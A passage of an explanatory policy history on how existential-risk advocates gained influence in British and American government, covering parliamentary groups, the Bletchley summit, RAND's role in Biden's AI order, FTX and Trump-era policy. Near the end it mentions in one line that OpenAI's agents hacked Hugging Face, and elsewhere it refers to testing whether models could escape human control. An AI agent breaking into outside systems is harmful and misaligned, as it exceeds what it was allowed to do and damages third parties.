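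Jones and colleagues concluded that politicians soon abolish strong institutions for protecting future people, while the weak ones they tolerate can't do enough. They thought a small step was better than none, so they recommended an All-Party Parliamentary Group, an informal group of MPs and members of the House of Lords from several parties who share an interest. These groups have no powers or public money, so a charity or company often pays for their staff. They also give outside organisations access to politicians. Jones and colleagues suggested that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, or the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, might support one.

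The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations held its first meeting in October 2017. CSER, which had helped create the student society a year earlier, provided the secretariat. The members elected Daniel Zeichner, the MP for Cambridge, as chair. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER, was another officer. He was one of the field's best-known advocates and already sat in the House of Lords, so the students didn't need anyone to introduce them to a legislator.

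However, founding such a group takes only about ten interested parliamentarians, and Parliament has several hundred of these groups on a wide range of subjects. This group's existence showed that the students had access, but not that anyone in government was paying attention.

### What the money bought

At first, few parliamentarians paid attention to the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. In March 2019 it had 23 members, few of whom came to its events. It then hired two part-time staff with grants from the field's usual funders, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. Membership reached 75 in April 2020 and 108 in June 2021. But joining requires no commitment, and *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) counted only seven MPs as highly engaged.

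The first annual report from the APPG for Future Generations covers 15 months and £38,000 of spending. It describes a letter to party leaders and their manifesto writers, which researchers at the Oxford and Cambridge centres signed before the 2019 election. The group's staff found no evidence that the letter influenced any manifesto, and wrote that the group had not yet led to any concrete change in British policy or law.

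The group spent £63,500 over the next 13 months, which paid for about 1.7 full-time staff. Brian and Hilton scored the group at 59% on its goals, against a target of 80%. Four of the goals were administrative, such as filing accounts and holding the annual meeting. Others were much harder, such as getting the government to adopt a policy the group had proposed.

Brian and Hilton claimed two policy changes that year. The first was in Scotland, where the group helped an MP draft a resolution on future generations and the governing party then put a version of it in its manifesto. The second was a promise by the British government to review how it assesses national risks. They also counted a House of Lords inquiry from the year before, and estimated that the group produced a major policy success for about every £35,000.

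That would be very cheap, but the three successes were a manifesto promise, a promise to hold a review and a committee that could only make recommendations, rather than enacted policies. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, still cited all three as a track record when it recommended the group for funding in *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

### Rees asks for an inquiry

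The Lords inquiry is the best example of a personal tie's influence. Each year a committee of peers chooses a few subjects for special inquiries, and in 2020 it had 24 proposals. Rees presented his on July 13, according to the transcript in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020). He called Covid-19 "a wake-up call" and pointed out that the government, in its public risk register, had expected a new virus to kill up to 100 people. He asked the peers to think like insurers and multiply the probability of a catastrophe by its cost. On that basis, he said, current spending was "peanuts" and Britain should be spending billions or tens of billions of pounds on prevention and preparation.

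Rees also told them that 21 peers were already interested. The parliamentary group had worked with him on the proposal, and its staff counted 16 other members among his supporters. Earl Howe, a Conservative on the committee, wanted the inquiry to leave Covid to the many other investigations, and Rees agreed at once. On July 29 the House of Lords (2020) approved two inquiries, one on risk planning and the other on sport and recreation.

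The group's staff probably overestimated their influence. They thought it unlikely that anyone would have investigated Britain's risk management without them, because nobody else was calling for it. But Howe had pointed out that another parliamentary committee was already studying biosecurity and had questioned officials about the latest national risk assessment. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the new inquiry, later told the House of Lords (2023) that the poor response to Covid had led Rees to propose it, and did not mention the group.

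Rees had published a book on threats to civilisation in 2003 and had sat in the Lords since 2005. His connections and his message were much the same in 2015 as in 2020, so the pandemic must have made a large difference. But the committee had 24 proposals to choose from, and it could easily have picked another without a respected peer to argue for this one and other peers willing to back him. Kingdon's idea of a policy window fits this case well, with Rees as the policy entrepreneur who had a proposal ready.

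### The same advice from several directions

The group's claim about the government's review of risk assessment is weaker. Its staff wrote a paper on the lessons of Covid for risk management, and in November 2020 Cabinet Office officials told them privately that a review would take place. The government announced it the following March. A deputy national security adviser also sent Sam Hilton, who ran the group, a letter of thanks.

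Brian and Hilton gave the group 85% of the credit and thought there was about a one in three chance that the review would have happened anyway. They admitted that before writing the paper they would have put this chance below 10%, but they raised it because success had come so easily that officials might already have been planning a review. This reasoning is good and could have gone further. Part of their evidence was the attendance at the paper's launch in February 2021, three months after officials had made the private promise. By November the Lords inquiry had also begun, and Covid had given the government an obvious reason to review its methods.

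Brian and Hilton acknowledged help from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank originally called Alpenglow. It specialises in turning the field's research into proposals that officials can use, and it had helped the group approach the government. Hilton contributed to its report on extreme risks, *Future Proof*, published in June 2021. When the minister Penny Mordaunt launched a consultation on national resilience that year, she mentioned the Oxford and Cambridge centres. Brian and Hilton thought her speech borrowed its main themes from *Future Proof*, but they described their own influence on the consultation as unclear and probably small.

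One of the think tank's main proposals was a chief risk officer for the whole government. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a paper on the Cambridge centre's website, recommended something similar, as did the Lords committee. Hilton had contributed to the think tank's report, and Rees had co-founded the Cambridge centre and was a member of the Lords committee. The agreement between the three bodies was therefore weaker evidence for the proposal than it might have seemed to a minister who assumed they had reached it independently.

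### What became of the Lords report

The committee had far better access than most researchers get. Its 12 members heard 85 witnesses, received 99 written submissions and saw a confidential version of the national risk assessment. They also spoke privately with two successive ministers about how to improve that assessment.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, found the government's system too secretive and biased against risks that were unlikely but would do enormous damage. The summary discusses power failures, supply chains, ageing dams and biological threats, but it doesn't mention human extinction. Arbuthnot's favourite example was a solar storm that could knock out the electricity grid. The inquiry may have attracted so much support because of this broad approach, since one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees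 had found that talk of global catastrophe scares senior leaders.

Ministers rejected only two of the recommendations outright. One would have required operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited emergency plans, and the other would have paid volunteers for missed workdays. Arbuthnot said neither was central. By this measure the inquiry did very well, since the parliamentary group's staff had cited research finding that governments carry out about 40% of what such committees recommend.

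But the government could agree to a recommendation without having been influenced by it. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), officials wrote that they had "identified separately" many of the improvements. For example, the government had already revived a ministerial committee on resilience and was rewriting its biological security strategy. Academics, local emergency planners and the Royal Academy of Engineering had also contributed to its review of risk assessment.

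The chief risk officer is a better test, because the government was not already creating one. Ministers promised to consider the idea after other reviews, but a witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that "that has not happened". The committee had also asked for the post, and it wanted an independent office to check the government's preparations. Arbuthnot complained in 2023 that the government's new resilience plan was "shy" about independent challenge. Both proposals would have given an outsider some power over ministers and departments, so they may have faced the same resistance that Jones and colleagues found in Israel and Hungary.

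The inquiry's most plausible lasting effect is on how far ahead the government assesses risks. The national assessment had covered about two years. The committee wanted five years as standard, and a 15-year assessment for slow-moving and very unlikely risks. Officials agreed to look up to five years ahead for some risks and to assess slow-moving ones separately. In July 2025 the UK government published *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks, with 26 entries on subjects from biosecurity to the economy.

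By then Labour was in power, so this change had survived an election. However, Labour had its own reason to continue it. The public inquiry into Covid published its first report in July 2024, and the government described its review of national resilience as a direct response.

### Sunak and the AI companies

Concern about extinction from AI reached the prime minister by a different route. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a light-touch plan that left AI to existing regulators. In April it promised £100 million for a taskforce, initially meant to help Britain build and use large AI models safely. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes how the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street that May, posed for a photograph with Sunak and met officials in the cabinet room. According to the official account of the meeting, they discussed risks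 up to and including "existential threats".

Six days after the meeting, the same three executives signed the extinction statement. In June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety and appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Matt Clifford became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology firms. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) points out that the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in it.

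The executives had access to Sunak because of the companies they ran, so they didn't need a peer or a student group to introduce them. The university network had helped make the subject respectable, and some of its members soon joined the taskforce. But there is no public evidence that Rees's committee or the parliamentary group led Sunak to take up AI.

The timing is consistent with the executives having persuaded Sunak. The taskforce already existed when they met, but its focus on safety and the plan for a summit came later. However, the extinction statement came out within the same fortnight, so the dates can't separate the effect of the private conversation from that of the public warning. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit. ChatGPT had been out for six months, and many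 governments with no connection to Cambridge were also worried about it.

Sunak also had political reasons. In *AI Safety Summit*, O'Sullivan (2023) urged Britain to use the occasion to take on a problem-solving role in AI governance. Britain had good reason to want such a role, since it had a major AI laboratory in London but no say over the European Union's new rules. Leading on AI safety was therefore clearly attractive to Sunak and required little of him, much like the requests that succeeded with Roosevelt and Clinton.

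### From Bletchley to an institute

Sunak clearly adopted the idea. Before the summit, he spoke publicly about the possibility of human extinction and announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce and would test new models. The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Quartz lists its main results as a declaration by the countries present, a deal to test companies' models before release, and a plan for an international panel of experts.

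In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill thought Sunak could fairly claim some successes, including the attendance of the US vice-president and the head of the European Commission. But according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), the Americans were reluctant to let Britain lead. Their commerce secretary used the summit to announce a US institute.

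The British institute was a real change in policy, with staff, money and access to models that few outsiders had. But it had no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Sunak said there was no rush to regulate. The companies had agreed to let the government examine their products but remained free to stop co-operating.

### The charge of effective altruist influence

Critics noticed how many people around the taskforce knew each other. Politico published a story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI plans and their links to effective altruism. In October 2023, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, written by the campaigning journalism group The Citizens for Byline Times, made a similar case. It reported that David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders.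 Paul Christiano was also a member of the taskforce, and his research centre was a partner in the government's work for the summit. His former housemate Holden Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, was advising the centre.

The government's taskforce answered in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the science department's normal rules on conflicts of interest. Hogarth was responsible for identifying and dealing with his own conflicts. The department didn't respond when The Citizens asked what the rules meant in practice.

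The ties were real, and the department should have explained how it handled them. But they don't show that effective altruists caused Sunak's change of direction. Krueger and Christiano joined after he had set up the taskforce and announced the summit. They could still have had considerable influence over which dangers the taskforce tested for. In 2023 few people outside the AI companies knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and many of those who did had done work funded by effective altruists. Any government that wanted such tests quickly would probably have hired some of them.

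The Citizens also mixed two accusations that need different evidence. It suggested that AI companies were using talk of catastrophe to distract people from present harms and keep out competitors, and that a philosophical movement was setting the agenda. Yoshua Bengio appears on its list mainly because Google had funded his institute in Montreal, not because of any link to effective altruism. A company that wants fewer competitors and a researcher who fears extinction may both support a summit on frontier AI, but they are likely to disagree about a law that would stop the company from releasing a model.

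### What Labour kept

Sunak lost the July 2024 election. Labour had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, which would have gone further than anything Sunak had done. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill to create them.

Labour put more emphasis on economic growth. Shearer and Davies (2025), in *Code Dependency*, describe its early language on AI as "bullish and deferential". Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, written by Clifford, presented AI as critical to the government's goals, especially growth. Fourteen months after helping to organise a summit on catastrophic risks from AI for a Conservative prime minister, Clifford was advising a Labour one on how to build more data centres and help British AI companies grow. He had kept his access to Downing Street even though its priorities had changed, so an adviser staying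 on under a new government is poor evidence that the adviser's earlier cause is still a priority.

In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would focus on serious risks such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or free speech. The same week Britain declined to sign the declaration from the next big AI summit, in Paris. British policy "took a sharp turn", according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025).

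The change was greater in language than in the institute's technical work. The institute continued to test frontier models and study whether they could escape human control. In 2026 it published the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that grew out of the expert panel agreed at Bletchley. Bengio chaired the report and more than 30 countries supported it, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the institute existed to deepen the government's understanding of frontier AI risks, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute has so far survived one change of governing party.

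The prime minister still has an adviser from the field. After Clifford stepped down in 2025, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, took over as AI adviser. She had worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had since closed, and then at OpenAI. Her new role gave her better access to the government than the Oxford institute's founders had ever had.

Official lists of risks show less of the field's influence. AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023, and Tech Monitor reported that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to it. In February 2026, when campaigners such as ControlAI were also briefing parliamentarians, someone asked the government to add scenarios in which humans lose control of AI to the register. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that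 the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk. The government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) that July. Defence Online (2026) reported that it added seven risks, including interference in British democracy and several cyber threats, and that the government was concerned about AI speeding up cyber attacks. Ministers would probably worry about these serious dangers even if nobody had founded a centre for existential risk.

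In October 2025 Sunak became a paid senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, whose chief executive had attended the Downing Street meeting in 2023. He said he would give the money to a charity he had founded with his wife. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs warned that people might think he was offering the companies unfair access to the government, and told him not to lobby it on their behalf until July 2026, two years after he had left office. The jobs gave two AI companies an adviser who knew how the government had made its AI policy. Because he took them after leaving office, they don't show that the companies had influenced his decisions as prime minister.

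## How did people worried about extinction risk gain influence in Washington, and how much survived changes of power?

People worried about extinction gained influence in Washington mainly by taking staff jobs in national security, where officials already thought about dangerous technologies. The best example is Jason Matheny, who has worked at Oxford, in the intelligence agencies, at Georgetown University and in the White House. He now runs the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government. Several colleagues moved between these places with him, and one funder supported him at two of them.

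### Matheny's route

Matheny, the field's best-connected person in Washington, started in public health. RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022) describes how he was working on HIV prevention in India when scientists announced that they had made polio virus in a test tube. He thought somebody would eventually be able to rebuild smallpox too. As he read about the subject, he kept coming across Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He didn't know Marshall, but he emailed him without being sure he had the right address. Marshall wrote back and invited him to visit, which was Matheny's introduction to national security.

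Matheny also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. In 2009 he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays for research for the American intelligence agencies. There he worked on detecting biological weapons and oversaw a large experiment in which ordinary people forecast world events. He became its director in 2015.

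He was open about his views. In 2017 he gave a talk to effective altruists about working in government, and when he took over RAND in 2022 he said he hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". But IARPA could want better ways of detecting biological weapons without sharing this goal, and his employers could judge him on ordinary work. RAND's board chose him from more than 200 candidates, so friends in the field probably didn't simply put him there.

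### The money and the colleagues

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank directed by Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It had asked defence and intelligence leaders about him in confidence, and believed that he combined government experience with an unusual concern about risks from technology. It thought American officials cared too much about staying ahead in technology and too little about accidents. It also worried that the new centre might attract regulation too early.

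He left CSET, which he had founded, for the White House in March 2021. Open Philanthropy, the centre's main funder, had given it another $8 million that January, and continued its support after he left with $38.9 million more in August, for a total of about $102 million. Dewey Murdick, another former IARPA official, took over as director, and told a reporter that the first grant had been "basically a risk" but that it had been working.

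Others took similar paths. Helen Toner left Open Philanthropy and later joined CSET's founding team. Jeff Alstott managed research programmes at IARPA, served in the same two White House offices as Matheny and then joined RAND. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar of cyber security, was another founding member of CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses released government records to show that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House to help with AI policy, using a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university.

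Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic has supported such limits. The Examiner describes this as a possible conflict of interest. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

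The records don't show that Moskovitz or Anthropic told Buchanan what to do. Many national security officials with no tie to either wanted to keep the best chips from China, and, as the Examiner acknowledges, donors often support people who already agree with them. The money probably mattered more because it paid people to study AI policy in 2019, when few others in Washington had much reason to. As a result, when a new administration looked for experts in 2021, it found many of them in one place.

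Open Philanthropy continued to support Matheny personally after he moved to RAND. It gave $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, and let Matheny decide how to spend it. It gave another $10.5 million that October on the same terms, and $2.5 million in 2024. Matheny put much of this into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Very few think tank presidents receive millions from a donor to spend as they like, though these sums are small beside RAND's budget of several hundred million dollars a year.

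### RAND and Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government and directed agencies to set standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped write the executive order. This is the best-documented claim that the field's network influenced a major American policy.

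Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), sent Matheny a hostile letter citing a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for Biden's order, especially its fourth section. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people often make recommendations to officials by sending them draft text. We can't tell from either description how much of RAND's drafting survived.

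Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. That claim is easier to check, because *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) sets out the recommendations in a page and a half, and the text of the order is on GovInfo, the government's online archive.

| What Alstott proposed | What the order did |
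|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Made owners report them, and told officials to propose rules on reporting foreign customers who train large models |
| Make developers protect frontier models from theft, perhaps starting at 10^26 operations of training | Made developers above 10^26 operations tell the government how they protect their models |
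| Require independent assessment of models, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Made developers report the results of their own safety tests |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies can share safety problems | Included no such safe harbour |
| Make sellers of synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines check their customers | Told officials to develop standards for checking customers |
| Require screening of DNA orders above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | Told officials to write screening standards, and agencies to make researchers they fund buy from suppliers that follow them |

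The order covered the subjects of five proposals, but usually in a weaker form, and it left out the power to hold back a model, which would have burdened the companies most. Cruz therefore overstated how closely the order matched the proposals.

The most striking similarity is the threshold of 10^26 for the amount of computation used to train a model. Alstott suggested it for security rules, and the White House used it for reporting. This doesn't show who copied whom, because if RAND was already advising the White House in September, Alstott may have picked a number that officials had chosen. Alstott also wanted to cover clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, while a cluster would probably have needed several times as many of the best chips then on sale to meet the order's threshold. The order also set a much lower training threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which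 doesn't appear among Alstott's six proposals. The White House was evidently using other advice as well, or making its own calculations.

Some details in Cruz's letter are wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, although Matheny had left in December 2023. But Matheny was still a trustee when Biden signed the order, so it was reasonable to ask whether RAND's president had a conflict of interest.

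Biden would very likely have signed some order on AI without RAND. ChatGPT had been out for almost a year, and the White House had already obtained voluntary promises on testing from the leading companies. RAND probably had more influence on the details, and perhaps on how prominent computing clusters and DNA were in the final text. This looks a lot like the subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, in which busy officials accept drafting help from people with similar goals. It must have helped that some of those officials had worked with Matheny or Alstott and knew how good their work was.

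Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had not needed a vote in Congress to issue it, which suited a small group of well-placed staff but also meant Trump could undo it with a signature.

### The Bankman-Fried brothers

Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, tried to gain influence much faster. In July 2020 his brother Gabe founded Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group that Sam funded. Gabe wanted the United States to be able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying an outbreak, according to The American Prospect.

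In the summer of 2021 the brothers lobbied Congress to spend $30 billion on preventing pandemics. Their advantages included money, Democratic control of Congress and an ongoing pandemic. But the Democrats' big spending bill ended up with far less than that for pandemic prevention, and Senator Joe Manchin then blocked it, according to a Puck article quoted by Election Law Blog.

They then turned to elections. FactCheck.org's profile *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022) describes a new group, funded largely by Sam, that promised to help elect "champions for pandemic prevention". The Hill's *Mystery PAC backed by crypto billionaire wants to stop next COVID* reported that the group had spent more than $22 million on candidates in seven states and hoped to create a caucus of pandemic experts in the House. Over $10 million went to one Democratic primary in Oregon. The group's candidate there, Carrick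 Flynn, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSET. He lost by a wide margin. The brothers also put $12 million into a California ballot measure on pandemic prevention, but it never went to a vote.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Bankman-Fried had been the second-biggest Democratic donor in that year's midterms, according to a Washington Post story in Stars and Stripes (2022), and he lost his fortune and his political influence within days. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Prosecutors had also accused him of making tens of millions of dollars in illegal campaign contributions to both parties, but they dropped that charge, according to Public Citizen's *Cryptobros United*.

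FTX's collapse quickly hurt groups that had relied on Sam Bankman-Fried's money. The leaders of his FTX Future Fund resigned and told grantees that many promised grants would probably never arrive. Fortune (2022) reported that ProPublica could no longer count on two-thirds of a $5 million grant for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. Stanford took down its announcement of the $1.5 million it had received for pandemic research, according to Devex. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics. ChainCatcher's *Before the FTX Collapse, SBF's Brother Invested Millions to Prevent a Pandemic*, a repost of another Post investigation, puts the network's spending on pandemic prevention at $70 million or more.

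The dates don't support blaming the FTX scandal for the failure of the field's pandemic proposals. The $30 billion request had failed about a year before FTX collapsed, and Flynn had already lost in May. The collapse did remove people and money that might have supported a second attempt. Other proposals survived, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed that December, weeks after the bankruptcy, even though opponents could have used the scandal to discredit a bill about extinction.

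The damage to the field's reputation is harder to measure, and nobody has counted the meetings that officials declined because of FTX. But three years after the scandal, opponents still brought up FTX's founder, a convicted fraudster, when they described the field's donors.

### Critics take office

Conservatives had begun to attack the field's network before Trump won. In April 2024 The Federalist (2024) accused organisations funded by Open Philanthropy of creating a "pipeline" of effective altruists into the Biden administration. It named Paul Christiano, who had just joined the government's new AI Safety Institute. (The Horizon fellowship, which places technical staff in government offices, attracted similar complaints.)

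After the election, critics like these had allies in the White House. Trump made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed public hostility to AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". The figure came from the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a few donors connected with effective altruism, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that the organisation believed technology had drastically improved human well-being.

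Weiss-Blatt was right that the money came from a small group of donors. But her total included money for studying the risk as well as reducing it, so much of it presumably paid for research that few voters have heard of. The total is therefore poor evidence that donors caused the public's dislike of AI.

The new officials had their own close network. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been chief of staff at the investor Peter Thiel's firm, and the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government, describes both him and Vice President JD Vance as Thiel's acolytes. Kratsios and Sacks also lead the president's council of science advisers together. Pirate Wires reported that Biden's senior AI staff mostly went to universities and think tanks, while some joined AI companies. They kept their expertise, but the officials now making policy had different contacts.

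Some in the field looked for conservative allies outside the administration. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it. They were useful allies, but Bannon already distrusted the technology companies and held no office, so his signature doesn't show that anyone in the field had persuaded him or that he could persuade Trump.

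The field's advocates also talked more about national security. When Trump signed an order on AI and cyber security in June 2026, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, praised him for recognising that the technology was powerful enough to threaten "our national security, our economy". Aguirre also warned that voluntary arrangements were not enough (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

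### The calls to Trump in May 2026

The clearest public example of private access to Trump on AI comes from the history of that order, and the people with access opposed regulation. In the spring of 2026 the White House was meeting technology companies about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was alarmingly good at finding flaws in software. Encode AI, an advocacy group, summarised reports by The New York Times and Politico that officials were considering an order requiring the government to test and approve models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared the idea to drug approval.

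Some of Trump's friends in the industry objected. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported on May 22 that Sacks, who had left his White House post, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had played a key role in lobbying Trump not to sign an order. Eleven days later Trump signed one that relies on voluntary cooperation. It asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before they give the models to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the order as largely an extension of what the leading companies were already doing.

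Sacks and Zuckerberg appear to have gained at least a delay, but how much they changed the text is less clear. Officials may have dropped compulsory approval before the calls, and Trump had opposed most regulation of AI throughout his term. Still, there is no comparable public evidence that anyone from the field reached Trump at a decisive moment.

Events had put the order on the agenda. A year earlier, the same officials had shown little interest in testing models before release. A model that could break into computer systems seems to have changed their minds, and they responded to that danger rather than to the risk of extinction.

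### A divided White House

By September 2026 Trump's advisers were openly disagreeing over AI regulation, and reporters described two sides. The main account came from The Atlantic, which Raw Story summarised in *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were "seen as open to regulation". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted the government to stay out of the way. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut ties with Anthropic because it refused to drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

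When asked on September 10 whether he worried that AI might cause human extinction, Trump answered, "No, I don't have any" concerns, and added that his worry was losing to China. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, attributes the exchange to a Bloomberg reporter who was there. Four days later, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Yet on October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

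No public account identifies anyone who changed Trump's mind in those three weeks, and he may not have changed it much. A president who thinks AI is mainly a race with China could want a task force on superintelligence without believing that superintelligence might kill everyone. In terms of the five steps, the announcement is good evidence of attention to superintelligence but weak evidence that Trump had adopted the field's concern about extinction.

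Several public events could also explain his timing. Constantin reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and warned that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Trump was about to discuss AI with Xi Jinping. Because these events came so close together, almost anyone who had met Trump that month could claim some credit.

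CSIS notes that Bessent had spent months talking to AI developers about possible threats, and that the June order gave his department a leading role in sharing information about cyber attacks. This suggests that he took an interest because he was responsible for the financial system, and that he learned about the risks from companies. Members of the field may have spoken to him too, but none of these reports mentions it. Even less is public about why Wiles was open to regulation. Describing both as "seen as open" is also rather vague, since an official can be open to regulation without supporting any particular rule.

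### When a contact becomes a cost

In 2023 the heads of the AI companies could get a meeting with almost any government, and when they took extinction seriously, politicians tended to as well. In Trump's Washington the same people could be a hindrance. Trump mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel", and according to Raw Story, Vance was suspicious of why AI companies suddenly wanted regulation. That suspicion is rational if officials think a company stands to gain from the rules it asks for. It also means that Anthropic executives may be poor messengers for the field, even when they are right.

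Being close to Trump also has drawbacks. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported in early October that the industry had received a warm welcome at the White House but was preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. An executive who appears beside the president to influence his administration may find it harder to influence the next one. Kahn reports that much of the MAGA movement wants AI regulation, so good relations with Trump don't guarantee his voters' support.

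### What lasted

Screening of synthetic DNA survived the change of president better than any other policy. The rule that federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that screen their orders had lapsed with Biden's order, but Trump renewed it in May 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, went further and called for enforcement rather than relying on researchers or suppliers to vouch for themselves. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, this was one of the main recommendations the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had made for the plan. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of that centre, so the field's network probably helped.

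But Trump's officials had their own reasons to agree. The order that renewed screening was mainly about dangerous biological research, which many Republicans blame for Covid. Screening is also cheap and places no requirements on the large AI companies. Officials who distrusted effective altruists could support it anyway.

Government testing of AI models survived in a weaker form. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and continued to evaluate frontier models. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, although the emphasis has moved from AI safety to security. The main loss was the Biden-era requirement that developers report their tests. The center also had no law to protect it, unlike the assessment of catastrophic risks that Congress ordered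 in 2022.

Most of the people left the government but stayed close to policy. Matheny still runs RAND, Buchanan returned to Georgetown, and Christiano went back to his research nonprofit and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. They still know how to test a model or draft a rule, but that knowledge does little for policy while nobody in power asks for it. The law used to bring Buchanan into the White House also remains available, and he pointed out to the Examiner that Trump has used it to hire AI experts.

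## What has the field spent on placing people in government, and what has it gained?

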